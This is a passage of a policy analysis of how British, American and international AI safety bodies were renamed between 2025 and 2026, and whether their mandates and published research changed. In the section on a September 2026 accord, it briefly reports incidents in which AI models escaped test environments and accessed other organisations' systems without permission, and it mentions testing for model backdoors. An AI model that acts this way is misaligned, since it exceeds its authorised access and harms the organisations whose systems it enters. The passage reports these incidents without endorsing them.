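Howard Lutnick was blunter in the US Department of Commerce's June 2025 statement. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and said innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards".

This is a puzzling complaint about the US AI Safety Institute, which had no power to limit anybody. Lutnick then promised that American systems would "remain secure to our national security standards", using the same justification he had just called a disguise. His words make more sense as a criticism of foreign regulators and of Biden's AI policy in general, which had imposed reporting duties on some developers.

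Companies were the main audience. The US Commerce Department described the renamed centre as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. Government" for testing, and its headline called the centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Foreign governments were another audience, since one of the centre's tasks was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. Lutnick credited Trump's direction, which shows that Trump had authority over the decision but not that he proposed the wording.

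The idea of an American AI testing body without "safety" in its name predates the second Trump administration. On 9 September 2024, two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a bill in the House of Representatives to create a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" under NIST's director. US Congress' *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024) leaves "safety" out of its title and the centre's name but uses it throughout the list of duties, usually in the phrase "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety". The competing Senate bill provided for "an institute on artificial intelligence", as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *FAIIA/AIARA Comparison Table* (2024).

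The House bill would have given the centre $10 million for its first year and closed it after six years. It would also have prohibited federal, state and local agencies from using information that companies shared with the centre to regulate those companies. Its sponsors had evidently considered the fear that testing would lead to regulation, and they addressed it in the legal text, which is more binding than a name.

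House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) records that the committee passed the bill on 11 September and that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and ARI endorsed it. ARI is the advocacy group that later welcomed Lutnick's announcement. The bill never became law, and AGORA's database of AI legislation lists it as defunct in the entry *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024).

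Lutnick's centre shares the word "Center" with the one in the bill, and its remit is worded similarly. The sponsors wanted research on "demonstrable safety risks", and the US Department of Commerce told the renamed centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". The similarity could be a coincidence, because critics of speculative fears about AI often use the word "demonstrable". Still, the bill shows that members of both parties, and the largest developers, could accept a testing body with a neutral name while Biden was president. Leaving "safety" out of the name was therefore not in itself a sign of hostility to safety work. Lutnick's remarks about censorship are better evidence of hostility.

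### Names without a complaint

The Network and NIST gave uncontroversial reasons. The UK government announced the Network's new name in December 2025, saying that the change reflected "evolving priorities" and would help the science of measurement keep up with AI development. It said members would "re-double their shared focus" on that science, which suggests more of the same work. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, described trust as a condition for people to adopt the technology.

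None of this explains why the network dropped "safety" from its name. An "International Network for AI Safety Measurement" could have had the same priorities. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) noted the omission in its headline. Two of the ten members had already dropped the word from the names of their own bodies, so the old title no longer described everyone in the group. This alone might have been reason enough for the change, but members may also have wanted to make an American delegation comfortable.

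NIST explained the consortium's new name to companies and universities that might join. MLex's *US NIST renames AI consortium and seeks new members* (2026) reports that the agency said the name reflected "newly expanded goals" and that the group would focus on "AI measurement, innovation and adoption". *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026), from ANSI, the private body that coordinates American standards, adds the promotion of American AI technology to the list. FedScoop reports that the recommendation behind the change was for a measurement science that would "promote the development of AI".

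In May NIST said the consortium would continue "some" of its previous work. In its July 2026 *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST changed this to "much". It also expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August, which implies that they had largely stopped and that, for members, the renaming was a restart as well as a change of direction.

NIST requires members to sign an amended research agreement that restricts them to one approved paragraph when they describe the consortium in public. The paragraph says the consortium's purpose is to promote "innovative and secure development and use of AI" and does not use the word "safety". NIST warns that it "will take appropriate action" against members who go further, and it asks them to submit draft opinion pieces for clearance. Avoiding implied endorsements of commercial products would be an ordinary reason for such a rule. But the rule also makes members'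 public statements poor evidence of what the consortium does, because every member that mentions it will repeat the official description.

### What commentators made of it

Observers disagreed about the British change within hours. Meyer thought the institute had become narrower by giving up societal risks, and that the government was "falling into lockstep" with Trump. MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) described a "broadened role" that added crime to the institute's earlier concern with extreme risks. Both were summarising the same press release, and their accounts are compatible, because Meyer focused on what the government had excluded and MLex on what it had added.

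Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told Meyer that the government appeared to be "signaling it no longer sees bias and discrimination as a priority concern". He took this message to be true and thought people would suffer from the neglect, so he was using "signal" in a different sense from the signalling reading.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, saw a turn towards defence. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf, pointed to the renamed government institute's partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory and to recent announcements that large AI companies would supply models for national security use. She worried that the government institute might, "under the banner of security", examine such systems superficially and declare them fit for use before they were ready. She wanted evaluators to be independent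 of industry partnerships.

She is warning about a real problem, because a body that relies on developers for access has a reason not to offend them, but the problem would have existed under the institute's old name too. She may have read too much into the announcement of the defence partnership. Kyle described the laboratory's role as assessing how frontier models could help people do dangerous science, which is a different task from approving models for the armed forces. Whether the first task leads to the second depends on later decisions that the new name does not determine.

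In the United States, Carvao (2025) wrote that the change from AISI to CAISI was "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities", from reducing long-term risks and being accountable to the public towards innovation, speed and competition with other countries. Lutnick's words support this as a description of what the administration wanted. But Carvao was writing a month after the announcement, when the centre had had little time to do anything differently, so his account is a much better guide to the government's priorities than to the centre's work.

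ARI's president, Brad Carson, took the opposite view and welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", citing the emphasis on testing models and finding security vulnerabilities. He had an interest in saying so, because his group had campaigned for a permanent testing body and he wanted Congress to fund the centre. His statement was addressed to Republicans, who would be more willing to pay for the centre if they thought of it as their own. But he was right that the administration could have closed the institute and chose not to.

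Carvao and Carson may both be right, because a government can care less about AI risk than its predecessor did and still want to know whether a model helps people make a weapon.

### How Washington responded

Britain and the Network may have chosen their names to keep the United States involved, and the United States did stay. It chaired the Network when work began in 2024, and it was still on the membership list that the UK government published in December 2025, after nearly eleven months of an administration hostile to the word "safety". The list does not show how much any member contributes, though, and a government can remain a member while sending junior officials or ignoring the Network's documents. Britain also took over as coordinator. Washington may have wanted less responsibility for the group, or the members may have wanted the largest institute to run it.

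The bilateral agreements provide somewhat better evidence. In April 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum under which their institutes would test models together. In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, they signed a broader technology agreement that provides for continued partnership between the AI Security Institute and CAISI, including work on measurement and on the capabilities of the most advanced models. The cooperation began between two "safety" institutes under Biden and Sunak, and it continued after both governments changed and both institutes were renamed.

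The dates don't strongly support the idea that the new British name saved the partnership. The Network had "safety" in its title for almost the whole of 2025, and the Americans did not leave it. Canada's institute, which belongs to the same group, kept the word in its own name. If the US administration had refused to work with anyone who used the term, it would have acted sooner.

American officials also had good reasons to cooperate whatever the British institute was called. In Munich, Kyle claimed that Britain had built the world's largest government team studying AI capabilities and risks, and he offered allies its results on foreign models. The staff of the two institutes had been working together for months. If the United States would have kept cooperating under the old name too, we can infer almost nothing about the effect of the new name from its decision to continue.

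The new names may still have influenced Washington. American officials may have been ready to leave the Network and stayed because they knew a new name was coming, and Kyle's choice may have made it easier for them to defend the partnership to their superiors. Finding out would require their private correspondence or a comparable institute that lost American cooperation because it kept its old name. In any case, relations between the two governments depended on larger matters. The United States suspended the technology agreement over a trade dispute in December 2025, ten months after Kyle adopted the word "security", which Washington was thought to prefer.

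### Testing returns in 2026, and so does the word

The sceptical government then moved towards testing. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), the order told agencies to work with companies to protect information systems against attack and American inventions against theft. It also set up a voluntary framework for government review of certain frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes this as coming full circle in 17 months.

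The comparison with Biden's policy is partly fair, because officials would again examine powerful models before their public release, with "security" in the title where Biden's officials would have said "safety". But it is also misleading, because Biden's order put obligations on developers, whereas companies could decline to take part in Trump's review. The administration seems to have objected to compulsion at least as much as to the word "safety". If so, an ally's institute that tested models by agreement was never doing what the administration disliked most, and renaming it removed only a reminder of Biden's policy.

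By September the word "safety" had returned to an American document. On the 29th Trump signed an accord with six technology executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* gives its full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

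The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the accord at length. The signatories declare that every company is responsible for "developing its own technology safely" and that the agreed measures are critical to "a safe future for everyone". Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies will meet regularly to set standards for making their systems safer.

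They agreed to four layers of checks. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor will then assess the same controls, and a committee of independent board members will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The monitoring covers cyber-attacks, biological threats and chemical threats, which Kyle and Lutnick had both listed. It also covers the "alignment" of the models, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developers intended. The companies undertake to make sure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A model could do this without any hostile person being involved. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects this risk to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed,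 in which models went beyond their test environments. Anthropic alone reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission.

The president who had removed "safety" from the name of a government centre signed a commitment that uses the word and covers accidents and loss of control. The incidents are the most likely reason, because they had turned a hypothetical risk into one that companies had to explain to the public. There is no sign that renaming any of the safety bodies helped bring the commitment about.

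The accord is still consistent with the administration's earlier objections, because it makes companies responsible for safety. An official who distrusts the word "safety" can accept it much more easily when a company uses it about its own products. Business Standard notes that the accord includes no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The agreement is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" and the signatories accept that it may one day make sense to turn the measures into law.

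The bodies' names still omitted "safety", including the US centre's third name, adopted that autumn. This makes the administration's attitude to the word harder to describe than it was in February 2025. The administration would discuss safety in a text but did not restore the word to the title of a public body, perhaps because opponents and supporters see a title first, or perhaps only because nobody thought it worth reversing Lutnick's decision.

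Other governments were less reluctant to use the word "safety". On 9 November 2026 the Office of the Prime Minister of Canada published the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published the same text the next day as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Both titles include "safety" and "security", 21 months after Kyle had replaced the first word with the second. The declaration begins with a commitment to AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all".

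## Mandates before and after each renaming

A body's mandate is the set of duties its government gives it in a founding paper, a ministerial statement or a list on an official website. Mandates are more informative than names because they include particular tasks, which we can compare before and after a renaming. But a mandate records only what a government permits and intends. Staff can leave a listed duty untouched for years, or start a project that isn't listed.

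### Britain drops one group of risks

The UK institute's founding paper of November 2023 gave it three functions: testing advanced models, doing basic research on AI safety, and exchanging information with other governments, companies and researchers. Staff would test models for dual-use capabilities (skills, such as biology or hacking, that can be used for good or harm), harmful effects on society, weaknesses in safeguards, and signs that people could lose control of a model.

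Kyle described the mandate under the new name in his 24 February 2025 letter to Onwurah. The table compares his letter with the founding paper.

| Risk | Founding paper, 2023 | Kyle's letter, 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks | Listed | Listed first | Kept |
| Crime | Mainly cyber-crime | Fraud and child sexual abuse, with a new criminal misuse team | Widened |
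| Bias and discrimination | Listed among effects on society | Excluded and left to other programmes | Dropped |
| Persuasion, privacy and trust in institutions | Listed among effects on society | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| Weak safeguards | Listed | Not mentioned | Unclear |
| Loss of control | Listed | Included as a risk for the future | Kept |

Bias is the only risk in the table that Kyle clearly removed. He also excluded freedom of speech from the institute's work, but it had never been one of the four test areas, so excluding it reassured critics but did not end any listed duty.

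The exclusion is also vague, because Kyle wrote that the institute would not focus on "issues such as" these two. The founding paper had included large-scale disinformation among the things that malicious people might do with AI. Kyle's letter would allow a team at the renamed institute to study disinformation as a hostile state's attack on Britain, which is clearly a security problem, or to avoid the subject because politicians like Vance regard research on misinformation as a step towards censorship.

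Kyle kept loss of control on the list by treating it as one of tomorrow's "security risks", citing the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Stretching the word "security" in this way let him rename the institute without dropping the risk that had most worried many of its founders.

The clearest addition was the criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on "a range of crime and security issues". Kyle also instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed". (Anyone can download and run an open model, while a closed one stays on its developer's computers.) The founding paper had not limited testing to Western or closed models, so this instruction probably changed the institute's emphasis more than its remit.

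Besides the Home Office, the partners Kyle named were the defence ministry's science laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's technical authority on cyber security. All four deal with crime, defence or espionage. This matters for the later direction of the work because partners bring problems they want solved, but the letter doesn't show how many of these relationships were new.

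None of these texts has legal force. The institute is part of Kyle's department, no Act of Parliament sets out its duties, and the founding paper stated that it was not a regulator. Kyle could therefore change the mandate with a speech and a letter, and a later minister could restore the work on bias the same way. The letter did create a political obligation of sorts. Kyle promised to keep both Houses of Parliament informed about the institute and placed a copy of the letter in their libraries, where members can consult it if they want to hold him to the new list.

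### What the United States added in 2025

The US centre published a strategic vision in May 2024, under its first name. It planned to test advanced models, write guidelines on evaluation and risk reduction, and do research. Its concerns included risks to individual rights, public safety and national security. A year later, the US Department of Commerce listed six duties for the renamed centre, and its NIST web page lists six under the third name.

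| Subject | Strategic vision, May 2024 | Statement, June 2025 | Web page, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines and standards | Guidelines on evaluating models and reducing their risks | Guidelines on measuring and improving security; help for industry with voluntary standards | Same, but with "NIST staff" in place of a named laboratory |
| Tests of American models | Tests for risks to national security, public safety and individual rights | Unclassified tests, by voluntary agreement, for risks to national security | Same |
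| Foreign models | Not a stated goal | Assess their capabilities, their spread and any hidden backdoors | Same |
| International competition | Not a stated goal | Assess the state of it | Same |
| Other US agencies | Coordinate work on AI safety | Develop tests with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence bodies | Same |
| Other countries | Cooperate with other safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"; secure American dominance of standards | Same, but with "NIST staff" in place of a named laboratory |

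The largest changes are all between the first two columns. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department gave the centre three kinds of work that its earlier goals had not included.

Assessing foreign models involves a technical task and one closer to market research. For the first, staff look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when they appear in a prompt, and for signs that a foreign government is using the model to influence people. For the second, they find out who has adopted the model and how widely.

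Tracking international competition is also a new kind of task for a body of this sort. Safety testers ask whether a model could help someone cause harm, which need not depend on which country is ahead. To track competition, the centre has to compare American and Chinese models on ordinary skills such as programming and mathematics. The same test can serve both purposes, since a model that programs well may also be good at breaking into computers.

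The duty to oppose foreign regulation is the oddest of the three, because it isn't scientific work. Measurement agencies have long sent staff to negotiate international standards, but the centre now both tests American models and speaks for American companies against foreign rules. If its tests found a serious danger in an American model, foreign regulators could cite the result. That gives the staff's superiors a reason to dislike such a finding, though it doesn't mean staff would hide it.

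The 2025 list leaves out individual rights and public safety. Unlike Kyle, Lutnick did not rule any subject out. He told the centre to concentrate on demonstrable risks "such as" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so staff could argue for adding others. It is doubtful whether the list covers loss of control, because the closest phrase, "covert, malicious behavior", is in the duty concerning adversaries' models. An American model that deceived its own developer would fit the list only if somebody could present it as a threat to national security.

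The second name also fits these duties poorly. The word "innovation" appears in none of the six, and most concern security in one sense or another. "Center for AI Security" would have been the obvious name to describe them, and it would have matched the British one. On the tracking reading, a body should gain duties suited to its new name. The US centre gained several duties in June 2025, but few had much to do with the name.

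### Duties that moved while the name stayed the same

Between the second name and the third, the centre's stated priorities changed again. In July 2025 the White House released its AI Action Plan, with more than 90 recommended actions. NIST (2026) told an advisory committee the following March that the plan named it in more than 25 of them, and its presentation gave five "focus areas" for the centre:

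- helping AI spread through the American economy;
- shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI;
- tracking competition with China;
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

The first of these is new. The June 2025 list mentioned adoption only in connection with foreign systems and did not include promoting AI at home. By March 2026 the centre was also involved in workshops on what keeps hospitals, banks and schools from using AI, which were meant to produce a plan for evaluation projects that would "lower barriers". An evaluation meant to reassure a hospital can use much the same methods as one meant to detect a danger, but the people who commission it hope for a different result.

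Nine months after the renaming, "innovation" described the centre's priorities better than it had at first. The Action Plan is a simpler explanation for this than the new name's influence, because it came from the president's office and assigned the tasks directly. The centre kept its testing duties alongside the new ones. NIST's presentation describes tests of whether attackers can hijack AI agents, and national security evaluations in which the centre coordinates other agencies and checks models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities.

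The Action Plan also recommended that NIST research whether Chinese frontier models follow "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". That is a test for political bias and restrictions on speech, the two subjects that Kyle had told the UK institute to leave alone. The task fits under "security" only because the models are Chinese. The American administration objected to government testers looking for bias in American models, at least of the kind that had interested its predecessor.

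The centre also kept its main tool from before the renaming, voluntary access to developers' models before release, but changed the terms. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST said these built on earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the Action Plan.

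The May 2026 agreements show how a written mandate can fall behind the work. Under the June 2025 list, the centre was to lead "unclassified" evaluations. The agreements also provide for testing in classified environments, with evaluators from other agencies taking part. The two do not strictly conflict, because another agency could lead the classified tests while the centre supplies staff. But the list does not mention classified testing, and the version under the third name still contains the word "unclassified".

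### The order behind the third name

Trump began promoting the term "super intelligence" a week before he signed Executive Order 14434, which made the term official, on 29 September 2026. In a speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, he argued that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. He told reporters that "Artificial Intelligence is like fake news", according to Business Today.

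The order prescribes the new terms and states that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting", according to the full text in Hindustan Times.

The order's opening section justifies the new term by the abilities of "today's frontier systems", which "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". This sounds like the tracking reading applied to a whole technology, with the government needing a new word because the machines have changed. But for now the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers far more than frontier systems.

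The statute, section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code, covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. The system takes in data, builds a model of it by automated analysis and uses the model to choose among options. The order applies the term "Super Intelligence" to every system that meets this definition, which probably includes spam filters that learn from examples and the software that recommends films on streaming services.

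The two terms cover the same systems, so replacing one with the other cannot add or remove a duty. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, notes that the order changes no statute, places no obligations on private parties and has no penalty or enforcement provision. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* describes the expected near-term effects as "procedural and administrative". Trump went further than his order on 8 October, when he posted that the White House considers people who say "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", though he named no punishment.

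The definition may change. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had until 28 November 2026 to propose a new one that reflects the abilities praised in the order's opening section, though the order does not require him to publish his proposal. Only Congress can change the statute, and Arnold & Porter point out that a new definition could be broader or narrower than the present one.

A narrower definition of "SI" could matter for the US centre because nearly all its duties now refer to "SI systems". If Congress reserved the term for systems of extraordinary ability, the centre's duty to study the adoption of foreign SI might no longer cover cheap Chinese models that are widely used but not considered superhuman. A change meant only to alter vocabulary could therefore accidentally narrow the mandate, though officials could fix this by rewording the list of duties.

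NIST quickly posted a notice that it was updating its communications "as directed". The page now titled *Super intelligence*, a general introduction to NIST's AI work first published in 2017, last changed on 30 September, the day after the order. It still links to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, under the framework's old title.

### Comparing the 2025 and 2026 lists word by word

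The centre's six duties under its third name are almost the same as those in the June 2025 statement. These are all the differences in wording:

| June 2025 | Autumn 2026 | Where the change occurs |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | "SI" | Eight times, in five of the six duties |
| "CAISI" | "CAISSI" | Once, in the duty on testing for national security risks |
| "the NIST Information Technology Laboratory and other NIST organizations" | "NIST staff" | The duty on guidelines and voluntary standards |
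| "the NIST Information Technology Laboratory" | "NIST staff" | The duty on foreign regulation and international standards |

The duty to coordinate with other agencies is the same in both versions. The later version still says "Department of Defense", although Trump had ordered a year earlier that the department be known as the Department of War. Whoever updated the page seems to have replaced one abbreviation and left the rest of the sentence alone, as we would expect from someone following an instruction about vocabulary.

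The removal of the reference to the Information Technology Laboratory is the only edit that could affect how the centre works. That laboratory runs NIST's other main AI programme and has its own goals, including helping the United States "dominate" technical standards for AI. The new wording leaves the centre free to work on standards with anyone at NIST. The edit may reflect a change in the relationship between the two units, or an editor may have wanted a shorter phrase. The web page is undated, so NIST could have made the edit months before it adopted the third name.

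The third name is the clearest case among the renamed bodies of a new title with unchanged duties, because the two lists of duties are so alike in form that they can be compared directly. With Britain or the Network, we have to compare different kinds of documents, written for different readers, and decide whether an omission was deliberate.

The centre's first publications under the new name also continue earlier work. On 24 November 2026 it asked for public comments on a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra help that a model gives people with a task. Testers were already measuring it when the centre still had "safety" in its name, so only the term "SI" is new.

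The centre's duties stayed the same that autumn, but the White House was taking a closer interest in who ran it. Different leaders can prioritise different tasks from the same list.

### The Pentagon's office under the same order

The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office, which took that name on 13 November 2026, supplies the armed forces with AI tools. These include Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps commanders follow a battle. The office is a useful comparison because the same order caused its renaming, but it has never been a safety body, so a dispute over the word "safety" cannot explain the change.

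The department promised continuity for requests for bids and partnerships as well as programmes, according to a release quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The office got a new logo and moved its website from ai.mil to si.mil. Its head, Cameron Stanley, called the new name "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going", the closest any official has come to saying outright that a renaming is meant as a signal. ExecutiveGov adds that the office would keep its current contracts and plans, including new models for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI hub, and an $821 million order for work on its data platform.

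The Marine Corps had already told its personnel on 23 October to write "Super Intelligence". According to its guidance, the new name did not change the rules on security, privacy, purchasing and responsible use, so a marine who wants to put a chatbot on a military network still needs the same approvals.

The department promised continuity on the day of the announcement. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that within two weeks the redesigned website listed only two officials, Stanley and his deputy, while earlier versions had named more. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven programme. An anonymous source said that the officer appointed to run it that summer no longer held the post and that several other senior jobs were empty.

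There is no evidence that the new name caused any of this. New leaders often reorganise an office, and a redesign gives them an opportunity to leave things off a website. But when an office changes its name, web address and published structure together, outsiders lose some of their means of checking whether the work has stayed the same. Comparing the office's duties before and after the renaming would not reveal this problem.

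### The Network's statement and the British announcement

The Network's two texts are harder to compare. All members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes jointly issued its *Mission Statement* (2024) at the launch. The December 2025 text is a press release from the UK government, one of ten members, and a press release has less room to list duties.

With that caution, the vocabulary changed a great deal. The mission statement uses the word "safety" fifteen times. The press release uses it twice, both times in the Network's old name, and does not use the words "risk" or "harm". In 2024 the members wanted to help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest ways "to minimize harm". In 2025, according to the British announcement, they wanted "internationally recognised approaches for measuring and evaluating the capabilities" of advanced systems.

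| Area of joint work in 2024 | In the December 2025 announcement |
|---|---|
| Research on risks and capabilities | The science of measurement and evaluation; capabilities mentioned, risks not |
| Common practices for testing, including joint tests | Kept, and now the main subject |
| Shared ways of interpreting test results | Partly kept, as "best practices" |
| Bringing in countries at every level of development | Not mentioned, though the UK institute's interim director promised to support partners |

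Testing was already one of the Network's four areas, and the mission statement described some members as offices that work on "AI safety and evaluation". So the Network put an existing activity in its new title and stopped mentioning the purpose that activity had served.

That purpose may well have survived. Officials who compare methods for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen are working on a risk, even if the press release describes the work differently. But the omission affects what members can ask of one another. A government that wanted the group to study ways of reducing a danger could cite the 2024 text's promise to suggest solutions. The 2025 announcement contains no such promise, so it gives more support to a government that would prefer to stop at measuring the danger.

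The British announcement also recasts the Network's past, saying it had "exchanged knowledge on AI evaluation and measurement" since its creation. This is true but incomplete, and it resembles Kyle's claim that his institute's team had always had the priorities he was announcing. The press release's summary calls the change a "re-focus", which suggests a new direction and fits poorly with the promise to "re-double" existing work.

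Neither text is based on a treaty, and the mission statement consists of plans and intentions. Removing a sentence from such a document therefore doesn't end any obligation, though officials may infer from the change which proposals are likely to succeed.

### The consortium's agreement and its six groups

In March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent members of the American consortium a revised research agreement without the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". According to the magazine, NIST now asked members to give priority to reducing "ideological bias", and had removed a passage that encouraged work on discriminatory behaviour in models. If the report is right, the consortium dropped "safety" from its working terms about fourteen months before it dropped the word from its name in May 2026. The renaming would then have followed a change in the mandate, as the tracking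 reading predicts, although that change was itself largely one of vocabulary.

The report is plausible because the administration was publicly giving NIST similar instructions. The Action Plan called for NIST to revise its risk framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". That instruction would have given NIST good reason to remove "fairness" from a contract as well.

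When NIST relaunched the consortium in 2026, it gave it three broad aims. ExecutiveGov lists them as an "ecosystem" for evaluating AI, wider use of American systems, and investment in science that uses AI. Only the first is clearly a job for a group that began as a forum on safety measurement. The work itself belongs to six task groups, whose titles appear in MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026):

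- **AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation Zero Draft**: tools for judging whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use, along with "zero drafts", early texts that private standards bodies can develop into standards.
- **Annotation for AI Risks and Validity**: a toolkit for assessing risks and impacts, through an existing NIST programme called ARIA.
- **AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods**: a ranking of the gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation.
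- **Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations**: the joint project with the intelligence services' research agency.
- **AI Documentation Cards**: standard templates for describing datasets, models and tests.
- **Chemical and Biological Security**: the exchange of new methods for measurement and evaluation in this field.

On its own, this list suggests much more continuity than the three aims do. NIST had presented the zero drafts, the documentation work and ARIA two months earlier, so at least half of the groups build on existing projects. None of the six exists mainly to promote American products. The chemical and biological group works on a danger that appears in the British and American mandates under every name the bodies have had.

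The aims and the groups probably differ because they are written for different readers. The aims match the language of the Action Plan, and FedScoop reports that NIST presented both the name and the new scope as a result of that plan. The groups have to attract engineers and laboratory scientists as volunteers, and volunteers want to know which problem they would be solving. This difference is close to what Meyer and Rowan meant by decoupling, although the list of groups is also part of the formal structure and does not show whether any of them has met.

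The bias group is the hardest to reconcile with the earlier instructions, because it will study misinformation, among other problems, and NIST was to remove that word from its risk framework. The word was evidently not forbidden everywhere. It seems to have been acceptable here because the users are intelligence analysts, who need to know when a language model they rely on is wrong or slanted. An administration that dislikes research on fairness can still want its analysts to have accurate information.

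None of the published descriptions of the six groups mentions discrimination against members of the public. The annotation group is the most likely to cover it, since ARIA looks at the positive and negative impacts of AI in use, and a biased hiring tool clearly has a negative one. The group's remit doesn't exclude such a tool, but members have no instruction to look for one. Under the older agreement, if *Wired* described it correctly, members were explicitly encouraged to do so.

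## Tests and research published before and after

An institute's published tests are stronger evidence of what it does than its listed duties are. The UK institute has published more than any other renamed body, and by autumn 2026 it had had "security" in its name for longer than "safety".

### What the UK institute published under each name

The table sorts the 95 posts on AISI's blog from 14 February 2024 to 26 October 2026 by the main harm mentioned in the title or summary. Each post counts once. A post about a model acting against its instructions goes under loss of control, even if it did so during a cyber test. Posts about how to run or grade tests go under methods unless they concern one particular harm. Some posts have no date, but their place in the blog's list shows which period they belong to.

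| Main subject | Year before the renaming | First year after | 14 February to 26 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological misuse | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cyber-attacks and cyber defence | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Crime | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Safeguards and attacks on models | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Loss of control and alignment | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| Social influence and effects on society | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Testing methods and general capabilities | 7 | 8 | 7 |
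| Several risks at once, or news about the institute | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 23 | 33 | 39 |

This count is rough because a post that reports a year of work counts the same as one that announces a new partnership, and some posts could go in a different row. Four of the loss-of-control posts in the last column describe models that misbehaved in cyber tests or simulated attacks. Moving them to the row with 9 posts would raise it to 13 and cut the loss-of-control row from 11 to 7. The first column has too few posts about particular harms to support percentages.

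Still, if the new name had redirected the work, security subjects should have grown fairly soon after February 2025. Posts about crime did appear within months, but AISI did not publish one mainly about cyber-attacks until February or March 2026, after its first year under the new name. Coverage of loss of control grew earlier and by more, although that subject fits the word "security" only if the model itself counts as the attacker. Coverage of social influence did not shrink.

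AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, lists six risk areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The institute described societal resilience as a new activity for 2025, covering problems such as overreliance on AI, economic instability from labour market changes, and AI agents whose interactions destabilise markets. It announced this work, on harms that can occur without an attacker, within three months of dropping "safety" from its name.

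Of the new research, the work on crime most clearly matches the new name. AISI and other parts of government wrote requests for help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors. Staff reworded and repeated these to make a larger set, then gave them to several models. Another model graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. AISI acknowledged that these early tests covered only text and single requests, and that they measured whether a model would comply, not whether its answer would be useful to a criminal. A later post describes a way to measure how much models help with three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios.

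Research on testing itself accounted for seven or eight posts in each period. In late 2025, for example, AISI presented a review that its staff had contributed to, which covered 445 language model benchmarks and found that popular ones often do not reliably measure what they are supposed to. Such research is useful whatever these bodies are called.

In December 2025 AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on its evaluations since November 2023 and treats them as one series. This suggests that staff did not replace the tests when the institute's name changed.

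### Whether bias was ever a large part of the work

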